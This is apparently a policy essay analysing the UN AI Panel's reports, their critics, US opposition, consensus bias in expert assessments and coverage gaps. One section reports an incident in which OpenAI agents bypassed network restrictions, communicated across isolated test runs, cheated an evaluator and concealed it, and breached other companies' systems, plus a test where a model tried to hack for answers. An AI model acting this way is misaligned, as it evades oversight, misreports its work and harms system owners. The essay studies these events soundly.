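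In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026), a doctoral candidate at McMaster University in Canada, credits the Panel with confronting this concentration more directly than earlier UN documents did. But McNeil objects that the Panel treats poorer countries' exclusion from the AI economy as the problem, so its remedies bring those countries into a market that a few companies dominate. McNeil traces the same approach through UN documents since 2019, in which the UN asks how more countries can take part in the AI economy but hardly asks whether they should adopt AI.

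The remedies in the Preliminary Report mostly fit this description. The Panel mentions private investment in local data centres, which governments can attract with reliable electricity, suitable sites and clear copyright rules. It also mentions cheaper access to companies' models, credits for computing time, programmes to keep skilled people from emigrating, and national or regional AI safety institutes. Countries could pool their resources, perhaps through a Global Fund on AI that the Secretary-General has proposed. The Panel notes that wider access to computing power would weaken the "coercive power" of those who can withdraw it, "while opening new markets for suppliers". Companies that already dominate the supply of AI would have little reason to object to wider access on these terms.

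McNeil explains that local investment may not bring local control, because domestic firms might build a country's data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. If the Global Fund relied on donated computing time and expertise from such companies, it would extend that dependence. The Panel concedes much of this, writing that countries relying on foreign systems may gain access to AI "while losing practical control" over its standards and safeguards.

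McNeil also complains that the Panel fails to recommend reforms that would redistribute control over computing power and data, but the Panel's mandate rules out recommendations. The better objection is that the Panel describes a narrow range of options. It doesn't discuss breaking up dominant firms or regulating their prices, and it mentions competition law only in a question about which legal frameworks will have to adapt. Its mandate would allow it to report what happened when governments broke up telephone companies or capped the prices of electricity networks, just as it allows the Panel to describe computing credits.

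A diagram in the Preliminary Report supports McNeil's claim that the Panel takes the spread of AI for granted better than anything the article quotes. It shows AI technology leading to access, then to adoption, and finally to economic outcomes. Beside adoption, it lists costs, uncertainty and resistance as "barriers". Suppose a health ministry considers an AI system for sorting patients by urgency, but decides that patients should speak to a nurse and hires more nurses instead. That is a political choice about what care should be like, but it could appear in the diagram only as resistance.

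The text around the diagram is more cautious. The Panel says repeatedly that access alone brings no benefit, and it gives reasons to refuse particular uses. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", and the Panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use in a language until someone has adapted and tested them for it. It also cites an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better than others during practice, but worse on a later test. A ministry could cite these findings to justify keeping AI out of clinics or classrooms.

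The Panel therefore treats individual uses as open to question and the general direction as more or less settled. It ends its review of the evidence by saying that most of the necessary instruments already exist and that "the open question is how to apply them". This is close to discursive depoliticization, in which people debate the means and take the goal as given. But the Panel did not choose this goal alone. The General Assembly told it to assess opportunities as well as risks, and many of the governments that asked for the Panel want more access to AI.

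McNeil is also too quick to assume that wider adoption must strengthen the dominant companies. A hospital can download a model with published weights and run it on its own computers. As the Panel points out, patients' data then stay in the hospital and the developer can't withdraw the model. Companies and research groups in France, China, the United Arab Emirates, India and several other countries have published such models. The hospital would still depend on chips, almost certainly designed by Nvidia. The Panel also stresses that nobody can stop other people from removing a published model's safeguards, a risk the hospital would have to accept.

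### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The argument about responsibility became more concrete in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was using cybersecurity exercises to train and test AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page about its September brief, no human directed the individual steps the agents took. Between May and July, they bypassed network restrictions and communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to download.

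OpenAI did not realise that it was responsible for the breach until nearly a week later, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Porcaro (2026) recounts this from Reuters reporting in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, and adds that the agents had breached several other public services. The data known to have been stolen at that point were fairly harmless answers to a cybersecurity test. A month later, Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, on the news site Axios, that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

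The UN Panel made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief. The accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives two explanations. The first is the neglect of basic cybersecurity, which it calls the "default interpretation and immediate lesson". The second is a "more insidious and grave concern", that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The Panel warns that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people can control more capable ones, though it does not predict a severe loss of control.

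Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), two of whom had co-written the July article on the Panel's independence, replied two weeks later in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They accept that a detailed study of the incident is useful, but they think the brief turns a company's misconduct into a technical mystery to be solved with more computer science.

They begin by asking why the Panel chose this case. In July the Panel had named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments as possible subjects for briefs, but the first brief was about none of these. The Panel had also said it would respond to pressing issues as they arose, and a breach involving one of the world's leading AI developers surely counts. Still, choosing an incident involving agents made it likely that the brief would be about how agents behave. A brief on child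 safety would probably have dealt more with companies' products and business models.

Tucker and colleagues also object to the Panel's language. The Panel includes a notice in its brief that words such as "goal", "cheat" and "try" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment. But the Panel also writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward to benefit their group. That goes well beyond describing observable behaviour, so the criticism is fair. Tucker and colleagues also suggest that the written reasoning of agents reflects only what text is plausible given their training and input. Even if that is true, engineers could still use the text to predict what an agent will do next, so they would have good reason to study it.

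### Misaligned agents or a negligent company

The table compares the two explanations. "Misaligned" means that a system pursues something other than what its developers intended.

| | Misaligned agents | Negligent company |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Training produced agents that pursued unintended goals | OpenAI ran capable agents with weak limits and poor supervision |
| Main evidence | The agents cheated an evaluator and hid it; other researchers have seen similar behaviour | OpenAI missed warnings and took nearly a week to discover its part in the breach |
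| Liability | Stronger case for making developers pay even when they were careful | Ordinary negligence law may be enough |
| Research | How training produces unintended goals, and how to detect and prevent them | How companies secure their tests, handle warnings and reward caution |

The two explanations are compatible, and the evidence supports both. In the press release, Bengio attributes loss of control to three things together: the system's goal is misaligned, it is able to act on that goal, and its environment does not stop it. OpenAI trained the agents and was also responsible for the environment, so holding the company responsible does not require deciding which of the two was to blame. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise discusses both misalignment in training and the coverage of the company's safeguards.

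Part of the disagreement is about words, since the two sides describe much the same process. Tucker and colleagues write that the system "did exactly what it was built to do". By their account, OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts became the logical route. Safety researchers would call much of this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developers did not want, and they regard it as a standard form of misalignment. The Panel stresses that the company did not get what it wanted, while Tucker and colleagues focus on the company's role in setting up the process.

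They do disagree about what will happen next. If negligence explains nearly everything, then better security, closer supervision and an acceptable way for agents to give up on a task should prevent similar incidents even with much more capable agents. If training regularly produces agents with unintended goals, good security may work for a while and then fail, because more capable agents will be better at finding the remaining gaps.

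Porcaro mentions a case from outside OpenAI. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a model tried to breach the institute's own systems to find the answers to an impossible task. The behaviour is therefore not limited to one careless company, which supports the Panel's reading. But the model again had no legitimate way to succeed, which fits Tucker and colleagues' explanation. A more informative experiment would give the same agents difficult tasks in well-secured test environments, let half of them report failure without penalty, and compare how often each half tries to break the rules.

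The Panel's emphasis is open to criticism even if both of its explanations are correct. By calling one "immediate" and the other "more insidious and grave", it ranks a possible future harm above a failure that has already happened. This is partly a value judgement about how much weight to give an unlikely or distant catastrophe. A reader who cares most about compensation for today's victims could accept every fact in the brief and reverse the order. Some critics of OpenAI would have gone further than the Panel. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the company treated its problem as "mostly prosaic" when it wasn't.

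### What each reading means for liability

Tucker and colleagues fear that talk of misaligned agents shifts blame from companies to their models. It may well do so in a newspaper headline, but in court the effect depends on the legal rule.

Under ordinary American negligence law, a victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A company could try to cite the Panel's reading in its defence, arguing that nobody yet knows how to control such agents and that it did what it could. That argument would be weak if the company had ignored warnings about its own agents. Researchers had also described the danger in general terms for years, so the company could hardly call it unforeseeable.

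Under a stricter rule, a firm that blasts rock with explosives has to pay for the damage it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, because precautions cannot remove the danger. Porcaro wants American courts to treat advanced AI as "ultrahazardous" in the same way. Evidence that nobody can reliably control AI agents would then weaken the developer's position, because it makes the agents more like explosives. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, supports a similar standard because it would move risk from the public to the companies that hope to make a fortune. The Panel's emphasis on misalignment could therefore help people who want to hold companies liable.

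The Panel does discuss liability in its brief. As Tucker and colleagues quote it, the brief calls civil liability an established way to place some of the costs of unsafe activity on those responsible, and says that advanced AI raises difficult questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm. Suppose an agent shuts down a hospital's computers. One company trained the model, another gave it access to the internet, and a third sold the hospital software with a known flaw. A court would have to divide the blame among them. If the damage came to $50 billion and the company at fault had $5 billion, most of the victims' losses would go unpaid, whatever the court decided. The Panel suggests that insurers could encourage companies to avoid such harm.

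Tucker and colleagues find this treatment of liability inadequate. They say liability for misconduct already gives governments enough reason to act, without relying on contested predictions of catastrophe. This is their best political argument, because a parliament could make AI companies pay for the damage their agents do even if half its members thought human extinction by AI was absurd. But liability mostly applies after the harm is done, and it offers little protection against a disaster that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue. People who take that possibility seriously will also want research on misalignment and rules that apply before deployment.

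The evidence available to the Panel may explain its emphasis better than any wish to protect companies. The Panel relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had engaged METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to assess the behaviour of its models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR's review would be brief, cover a specific set of questions and not fully investigate the causes. Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's report contained essentially none of its employees' reasoning. A panel summarising such material can say more about what the agents did than about why managers let the tests continue.

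Lawsuits can fill that kind of gap. Legal Theory Blog's *Engstrom & Qian on How Tort Law Drives Change* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study by two American legal researchers, based on internal company records, testimony, settlement agreements and nearly 90 interviews. They found that besides transferring money, lawsuits expose hidden risks, teach organisations to change and prompt legislators and regulators to act. Neither METR nor the UN Panel has the power to demand the messages in which OpenAI's staff discussed the early warnings, but a court could order the company to hand them over if someone sued it over the breach.

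## Two other objections: the panels overreach, or they understate the danger

The critics at Tech Policy Press want the UN Panel to write differently about companies and their power. The United States government would rather the UN had no such panel. Other critics accept an assessment but distrust what a group of experts will agree to say about danger. Some think reaching agreement weakens the warnings, and others think many experts take remote catastrophes too seriously.

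### The American vote against the Panel

On 12 February 2026 the United States asked the General Assembly for a recorded vote on the Panel's members. According to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), published by the UN information office UNRIC, the American representative invoked sovereignty and objected to the Panel "as currently constituted". Newsday identifies her as Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission. She said that the Panel and the Global Dialogue went well beyond the UN's mandate and competence, and that the UN should attend to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

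None of this concerned the Panel's findings, since its members had not yet met. The objection also fits poorly with the Panel's mandate, which does not let it recommend policy. It makes more sense as a prediction that reports will lead to rules.

At the New Delhi summit, eight days after the vote, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. According to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), his reason was that bureaucracies and centralised control would spoil the benefits of adopting AI. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, also recalled that Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". Kratsios had already told the UN much the same in September 2025,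 as Axios (2025) reported. The administration took its position before the Panel had any members, so nothing in the Preliminary Report can have caused it.

The US administration seems to oppose international control of AI in any part of the UN. In February 2026 it told the UN to concentrate on matters such as peace and security. On 23 September the Security Council, the UN body responsible for those matters, held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which convened the meeting, argued that AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. Kratsios still answered that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) adds that he did not think worries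 about control justified pausing development or creating new global structures. If the UN's mandate had been the main problem, he could have welcomed the discussion in the Security Council.

His alternative was national law. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, a Turkish report on the speech, he told other governments that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans, and that they should do the same for their own people. This is a respectable democratic principle, because voters can remove a legislature but not the UN. But AI agents cross borders. The Center on International Cooperation notes that on the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia's parliament can punish such a breach, but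 it has little power over how a company in California tests its models.

The fear of drift has some basis. The Associated Press report *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) describes Guterres as armed with the Panel's day-old September brief when he opened the General Assembly's debate and called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. In the same speech he demanded a future without killer robots, although the Panel's mandate excludes military AI. An American official could fairly say that the UN was already using its experts' authority to support a political programme. But Guterres did this, not the Panel, and a government that wanted to resist him could have pointed to the Panel's refusal to recommend anything.

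### Does Washington reject the evidence too?

A government can object to the body without disputing its findings. It can believe that AI agents are dangerous and still want its own legislature to deal with them. Most of Kratsios's statements are compatible with that view.

President Trump went further on 22 September. He told the General Assembly that the people who had predicted that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years were now saying "AI is going to kill us all". He was objecting to the findings, or at least to the people who warn of the danger. Borenstein points out that the 2018 UN report Trump had in mind put the world about 12 years away from 1.5°C of warming and did not predict that everyone would die. Trump also announced that his government would now call the technology "superintelligence". He was apparently willing to assume that AI will be enormously capable, which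 many researchers dispute, while dismissing the danger.

The linear model gives opponents of regulation a reason to attack the evidence, as Trump did. He could instead have accepted that agents had broken into other companies' systems and argued that American courts should handle the break-ins.

His officials have treated some of the risks as real. In June, Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quoted Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, on the "potential benefits" of working with other countries on certain problems, and reported talks with allies about national security threats. The United States has also negotiated with China, its main rival, which it probably would not do if it considered the dangers imaginary. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries held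 their first AI dialogue in the week of the Security Council meeting, and the Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between them on AI incidents.

The American attitude to the Safety Report is harder to interpret. TIME magazine reported in February 2026 that the United States had commented on a draft of the second edition but did not back the final text, though it had backed the first edition the year before. Officials may have disagreed with the contents, or they may no longer have wanted to endorse any such assessment. The second explanation fits better with what Kratsios has said, though this is only an inference.

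The Americans agree with the scholars who worry about depoliticization that international experts should not settle what a society does about AI. Kratsios's remark about legislatures is close to Colin Hay's view of politics as real choices that people make together. But the two sides differ on who would make those choices instead. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Helberg wants governments to approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, and to create conditions in which entrepreneurs can build and companies can invest. In Hay's terms, that leaves many decisions in the private realm, where McNeil and Tucker and colleagues think too many of them already lie. Preferring opportunity over safety is also as much a value judgement as the opposite preference.

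Some people who dislike both Trump's and Guterres's rhetoric would make the argument more technical. Henry Hoffmann, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, complained to Borenstein that both men push people to pick a team. He said that there should be no sides on whether powerful autonomous systems need adequate control, and that the interesting debate is about which mechanisms provide it. But most of the political dispute is about what counts as adequate. Two people can both want adequate control even if one would accept a breach a year in exchange for faster medical research and the other would accept none.

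### How consensus can weaken a warning

The second objection is that experts who have to agree with one another will understate the danger. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Michael Oppenheimer and his colleagues called for a fuller account of uncertainty in IPCC reports because they thought consensus tended to leave out extreme possibilities. They did not question its value in 1990, when the IPCC had to establish that people were changing the climate at all.

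Their main example was sea-level rise. The 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. Its models could not represent glaciers speeding up as they slide into the sea, and the report found no published basis for an agreed estimate. It therefore left the full effect of faster ice flow out of the numbers and described it in words. It suggested that this effect might add 10 to 20 centimetres to the upper end, and said that a larger increase could not be ruled out. But the previous report's range, in 2001, had gone up to 88 centimetres, so anyone who compared only the headline figures would have thought the danger had shrunk.

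All the models left out the same process, so their agreement did not guard against error. Later reports raised the figures. In 2021 the IPCC projected a likely rise of up to about one metre by 2100 under very high emissions, and said it could not rule out two metres. These are still projections, so they show how expert opinion changed but don't establish how far the sea will rise.

Even if a consensus process drops reassuring extremes as readily as frightening ones, it can lower the average estimate of damage. Suppose ten experts estimate the damage from some event. Eight say $10 billion, one says zero and one says $200 billion, so the average is $28 billion. If the group drops the highest and lowest estimates because nobody else accepts them, the average falls by nearly two-thirds, to $10 billion, because the highest estimate is much further from the middle than the lowest.

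This doesn't prove the group should have kept the higher figure. The expert who said $200 billion may be wrong, and an assessment that gave every alarming opinion equal weight would be useless. Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted the IPCC to explain why it set such possibilities aside, and to draw on evidence other than models, including direct observation and the climate's history.

### Erring on the side of least drama

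In *Climate change prediction*, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Oppenheimer and a colleague (2013) proposed a more general bias, in which climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" by preferring the less alarming estimate. They traced this to the scientific norms of restraint, scepticism and dispassion, which a dramatic prediction can seem to violate even when the evidence supports it. If they are right, a cautious scientist writing a report alone, with no pressure to agree with others, could still understate a danger.

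Two comparisons published in 2007 give their argument some support. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues compared observed sea levels with the projections in the IPCC's 2001 report, and Julienne Stroeve and colleagues compared the shrinking of Arctic sea ice with climate model results. The table also includes two well-known cases in which the IPCC's estimate was too high.

| Subject | Projection | What happened | Error |
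|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level, 1993–2006 | Just under 2 mm a year | About 3.3 mm a year | Too low |
| September sea ice in the Arctic, 1953–2006 | Loss of 2.5 per cent a decade (average of the models) | Loss of 7.8 per cent a decade | Too low |
| Warming after 1990 | About 0.3°C a decade if emissions kept growing (1990 report) | A little under 0.2°C a decade over the next 25 years | Too high |
| Himalayan glaciers | Very likely to disappear by 2035 (2007 report) | The IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010 | Too high |

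The overestimate of warming came largely from assuming higher greenhouse gas emissions than actually occurred. The Montreal Protocol helped prevent some of those emissions by limiting CFCs, which also trap heat. The glacier claim had a weak source that reviewers should have caught. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that the IPCC had sometimes overpredicted, but considered this less frequent than underprediction.

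The evidence of understatement is strongest for ice, where scientists understood the physics poorly and change could come suddenly. It is weaker for average temperature. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues reported that 14 of 17 projections from models published between 1970 and 2007 matched later warming, after correcting for differences in emissions and other outside influences. Experts seem most likely to understate a danger when they cannot yet calculate the process that could cause the most harm, and AI experts are in that position with loss of control.

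### Do the AI assessments understate the danger?

Nobody seems to have tested the Safety Report as Brysse and colleagues tested the IPCC. Doing so would be difficult, because the report has only two full editions, with few dated predictions to score. Writers who expect catastrophe have mostly complained about the caution of experts in general. One is Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI. His *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) argues that people who share his fears, including those who work in policy, often express them apologetically, and that listeners take them less seriously as a result. This resembles the idea of least drama, but it concerns how people talk and does not show that the Safety Report left out something its writers believed.

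AI researchers' opinions vary enough that a consensus can hide a good deal of disagreement. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 10 per cent or more. The Safety Report's 2025 passage on loss of control mentions the alarming view but gives no numbers, which could leave a minister thinking that only a fringe holds it.

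Borenstein summarises the September brief as a warning of a "slight but real" potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Two days after the brief, Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio spoke about the same events and told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He said that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and offer no convincing technical solutions. The two statements are compatible, because a threat can be unprecedented and still unlikely, but a government would be unlikely to react to them in the same way.

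One explanation is that the brief was weakened so that 40 people with different views could accept it. Another is that Bengio is more worried than most of his colleagues, and the brief represents the Panel's opinion better than he does. Only the Panel's drafts or individual members' estimates could show which is right. The Panel could easily publish those estimates without names, which would also answer the complaint by Tucker and colleagues that the Panel smooths over disagreement.

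An AI assessment can also understate the danger because it is out of date. The 2025 edition described broad agreement that AI at the time lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, and OpenAI's results for o3 came too late for the main text. A single alarmed author would have faced the same delay as a hundred authors. More frequent updates would reduce the delay, but they would not stop experts from softening their warnings to reach agreement.

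People who fear that the panels understate the danger share Hulme's complaint that consensus hides expert disagreement, and they propose several of the same remedies. They disagree with the depoliticization critique about what clearer warnings would do. Soares expects them to change what governments do. Sarewitz would expect new warnings to give the same opponents something new to argue about, as happened for years with climate change. Tucker and colleagues would probably object that a stronger warning about misaligned agents draws even more attention away from the company that ran them.

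### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that talk of AI catastrophe gives too much weight to a remote possibility. They are criticizing a way of thinking about AI rather than the two assessments, and Narayanan was a senior adviser to the Safety Report's 2025 edition. But if they are right, a report that gives loss of control a prominent place misdirects its readers.

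By "normal," Narayanan and Kapoor mean that AI belongs in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. Factories had to be redesigned before electric motors made them much more productive. They expect something similar with AI, because a better model does not automatically become a useful product, and hospitals or banks change their procedures slowly even when the product is good. The slow pace would give societies time to notice and correct problems.

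Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misalignment. In one thought experiment, a powerful AI system is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do so. They reply that nobody would give a system such power before it had proved reliable in less important work, where a tendency to take instructions to absurd lengths would show up early. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They would put most defences against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot detect whether it will be used for sales or fraud, but an email provider can scan for fraudulent messages however they were written.

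The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach complicates the argument about misalignment. It began during training and testing, when Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to discover misaligned habits safely, and OpenAI had not entrusted its agents with anything important. But the known damage was modest and may have been preventable, so the incident weakens the claim that early failures will be harmless more than the claim that people can learn from them.

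Narayanan and Kapoor also argued, in a 2024 essay on existential risk, that probabilities like those in the survey of researchers are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires, but nobody has a record of earlier encounters with superhuman AI. Even careful people can reach very different estimates. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

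This part of their argument resembles the depoliticization critique. They argue that a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that attaching a doubtful probability to such a belief makes it look like a measurement. They also warn, as McNeil might, that limiting powerful models to a few trusted companies would concentrate power. But they make factual claims about how fast AI will spread and how well people can control it, and they want governments to collect better evidence on both, because they do not think the dispute is mainly about values.

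That puts them closer to defenders of assessments than their reputation suggests. In November 2025, they and the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman and may escape control, published an article on their common ground. The two groups agreed that alignment is an unsolved problem and that governments should be able to follow what AI companies are doing. They also agreed that much stronger AI, if it arrived and spread within a few years, would not be a normal technology. They still disagree, largely in their forecasts of timing. Evidence could settle that disagreement, unlike the American objection to the UN Panel.

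## What the AI reports include and what they leave out

A report with no false statements can still give readers a lopsided picture through its choice of topics. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covered what general-purpose AI can do, which risks it poses and how people can manage them in 130 pages. In July, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covered benefits as well as risks in 36 pages. Narayanan and Kapoor think debates about AI give too much weight to catastrophe, and McNeil thinks the UN Panel gives too little attention to who controls the technology.

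| | Safety Report, February 2026 | Preliminary Report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | What AI can do, which "emerging risks" it poses, how people can manage them | What the evidence shows about opportunities, risks and impacts, in seven domains |
| Kinds of AI | General-purpose AI, especially the most capable systems | Mainly general-purpose AI, but also systems built for one task, such as screening for eye disease |
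| Risks | Crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, lost jobs, weakened autonomy: 52 pages (40%) | Most of the same, plus discrimination, surveillance, harm to children, neglected languages, concentrated power and environmental damage: spread over most sections |
| Benefits | A paragraph in the summary, no section | About 4.5 pages (13%) |
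| Work | 5 pages (4%) | About 1.5 pages (4%), together with the wider economy |
| Environment | No section | About a third of a page (1%) |
| Human rights | No section, but 7 pages (5%) on human autonomy | About 8.5 pages (24%), together with information, culture and child safety |
| Concentrated power | No section | About 1.5 pages (4%), with remarks elsewhere |
| Managing the risks | 50 pages (38%) | About 2.5 pages (7%), with suggestions elsewhere |

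The percentages leave out summaries, glossaries and reference lists, and the figures for the Preliminary Report are estimates because several of its sections share a page. Page counts are also a crude measure, since authors may write at length because they are unsure. Bengio and colleagues give loss of control eight pages and jobs five, but they also write that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control. Still, the reports clearly differ in emphasis. Half of the Safety Report's risk chapter is about people who misuse AI on purpose, while the Panel gives about a quarter of its text to human rights, information, culture and children.

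Authors may leave a subject out because their mandate excludes it, because the evidence is thin, because they are not allowed to recommend policies, or because of how they frame the whole topic. The reason matters for the charge of depoliticization because anyone can see and dispute a limit that governments write into a resolution, but readers cannot tell from the text that a question never occurred to the authors.

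### Subjects that fell between the two reports

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. Bengio and colleagues explain in a footnote to the new edition that its scope is narrower because it focuses on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems. The 2025 edition also had sections on market concentration and on the gap between countries in AI research, but the new table of contents has neither. India's information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, nevertheless writes in a foreword that the report reviews the concentration of power.

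The mandate did not require this narrower scope. At Bletchley, governments singled out safety risks from frontier AI but also mentioned human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. Bengio writes that the team narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation", because careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high and because other bodies, including the UN Panel, would cover the rest.

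That division of labour is sensible, except that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had no members yet when the writers stopped collecting evidence in December 2025. The Panel's later report covers the environment in about a third of a page and includes it in a list of evidence gaps. It mentions copyright twice in passing, but gives bias and privacy their own entries under human rights.

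So two groups of experts, each for a decent reason, gave governments very little information about the electricity and water that AI uses. I doubt this takes the subject out of politics, because people who live near a planned data centre can fight over its water supply without an international report. But they have weaker evidence than people who worry about cyberattacks.

### Military AI

Resolution 79/325 limits the activities of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue to "the non-military domain". The Panel therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons where armed forces are involved. The Safety Report also has no section on military AI, although its summary mentions cyberattackers associated with states.

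The line is hard to maintain because soldiers and civilians can use the same model. If a model can help a trained biologist make a virus more dangerous, the Panel may assess the risk from a biologist in a terrorist group but not from one in an army laboratory. Software flaws raise the same problem. The Panel describes how Anthropic's Mythos model helped find hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The Panel discusses what criminals and defenders could do with that ability, but armies and intelligence services would presumably be interested too.

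The exclusion also distorts how the Panel treats subjects that look civilian. The Panel writes that countries increasingly need computing power within their borders for "autonomy, leverage and national security". A government that reads this may buy chips partly for its armed forces, and its neighbours may respond by doing the same. The Panel can't examine whether any of these countries would end up safer, so it gives a security reason for buying chips but leaves out the main security argument against buying them.

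It also never mentions export controls, although the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China largely on military grounds. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), a mostly admiring commentary from Shanghai, lists export controls among the subjects that need early study.

In the resolution, governments reserved the military questions for themselves, so no reader could think that experts had settled them. Governments can negotiate about weapons in other forums, but everyone else loses an outside assessment. Parliaments and journalists would have gained more than most from one, because armed forces keep much of what they do with AI secret.

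### Thin evidence

The Panel lists seven subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains in single tasks add up across an economy
- what happens to jobs
- how much AI helps non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons
- energy use and other environmental effects
- the supply chain, from mining to discarded hardware
- whether laws and other governance instruments work
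- what the use of AI does to people and societies over time

The list is useful, and few companies would publish one like it. But thin evidence does not always keep a subject out of a report. Bengio and colleagues give biological and chemical risks seven pages and loss of control eight, while acknowledging that the evidence for some risks rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They defend their focus by arguing that the evidence dilemma is worst "where scientific understanding is thinnest". The environment would also have qualified on that basis, since the Panel finds that nobody measures AI's footprint in a standard way. Loss of control presumably gets eight pages because it could be so much worse than environmental harm, which is a reasonable ground for selection but not the one they give.

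Some gaps also exist because the people who have the data don't publish it. Companies that run data centres, for example, know how much electricity and water they use. One of the Panel's sources on the environment is Google's study of its own AI services. A minister who tells parliament that experts don't know enough about AI's energy use would be right, but saying "more research is needed" hides the fact that politicians could decide now to pass a law making companies report it.

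The Panel gives politics more attention in its discussion of jobs than its list of gaps suggests. It reports that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. The comparison is imperfect because the American figure covers only young workers. But if the conclusion is right, AI's effects on workers depend partly on things governments can change.

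More importantly, a footnote in the same chapter describes a large study in which economists, AI researchers and experienced forecasters estimated AI's economic effects under several scenarios of technical progress. Nearly all of the disagreement was within scenarios rather than between them, meaning that people who assumed the same progress in AI still disagreed about what it would do to the economy.

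At the July launch, Bengio had told reporters roughly the opposite, that economists who disagree about jobs typically have different expectations of how capable AI will be. A government that believes Bengio might put off its labour policy until forecasts of AI progress improve, but if the footnote is right, better forecasts would leave most of the dispute unresolved.

### Slowing, banning and owning AI

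Neither body may recommend that governments slow AI development, ban a kind of system or take AI companies into public ownership. But both may describe such policies and estimate their effects, so the rule does not explain why the bodies say so little about them.

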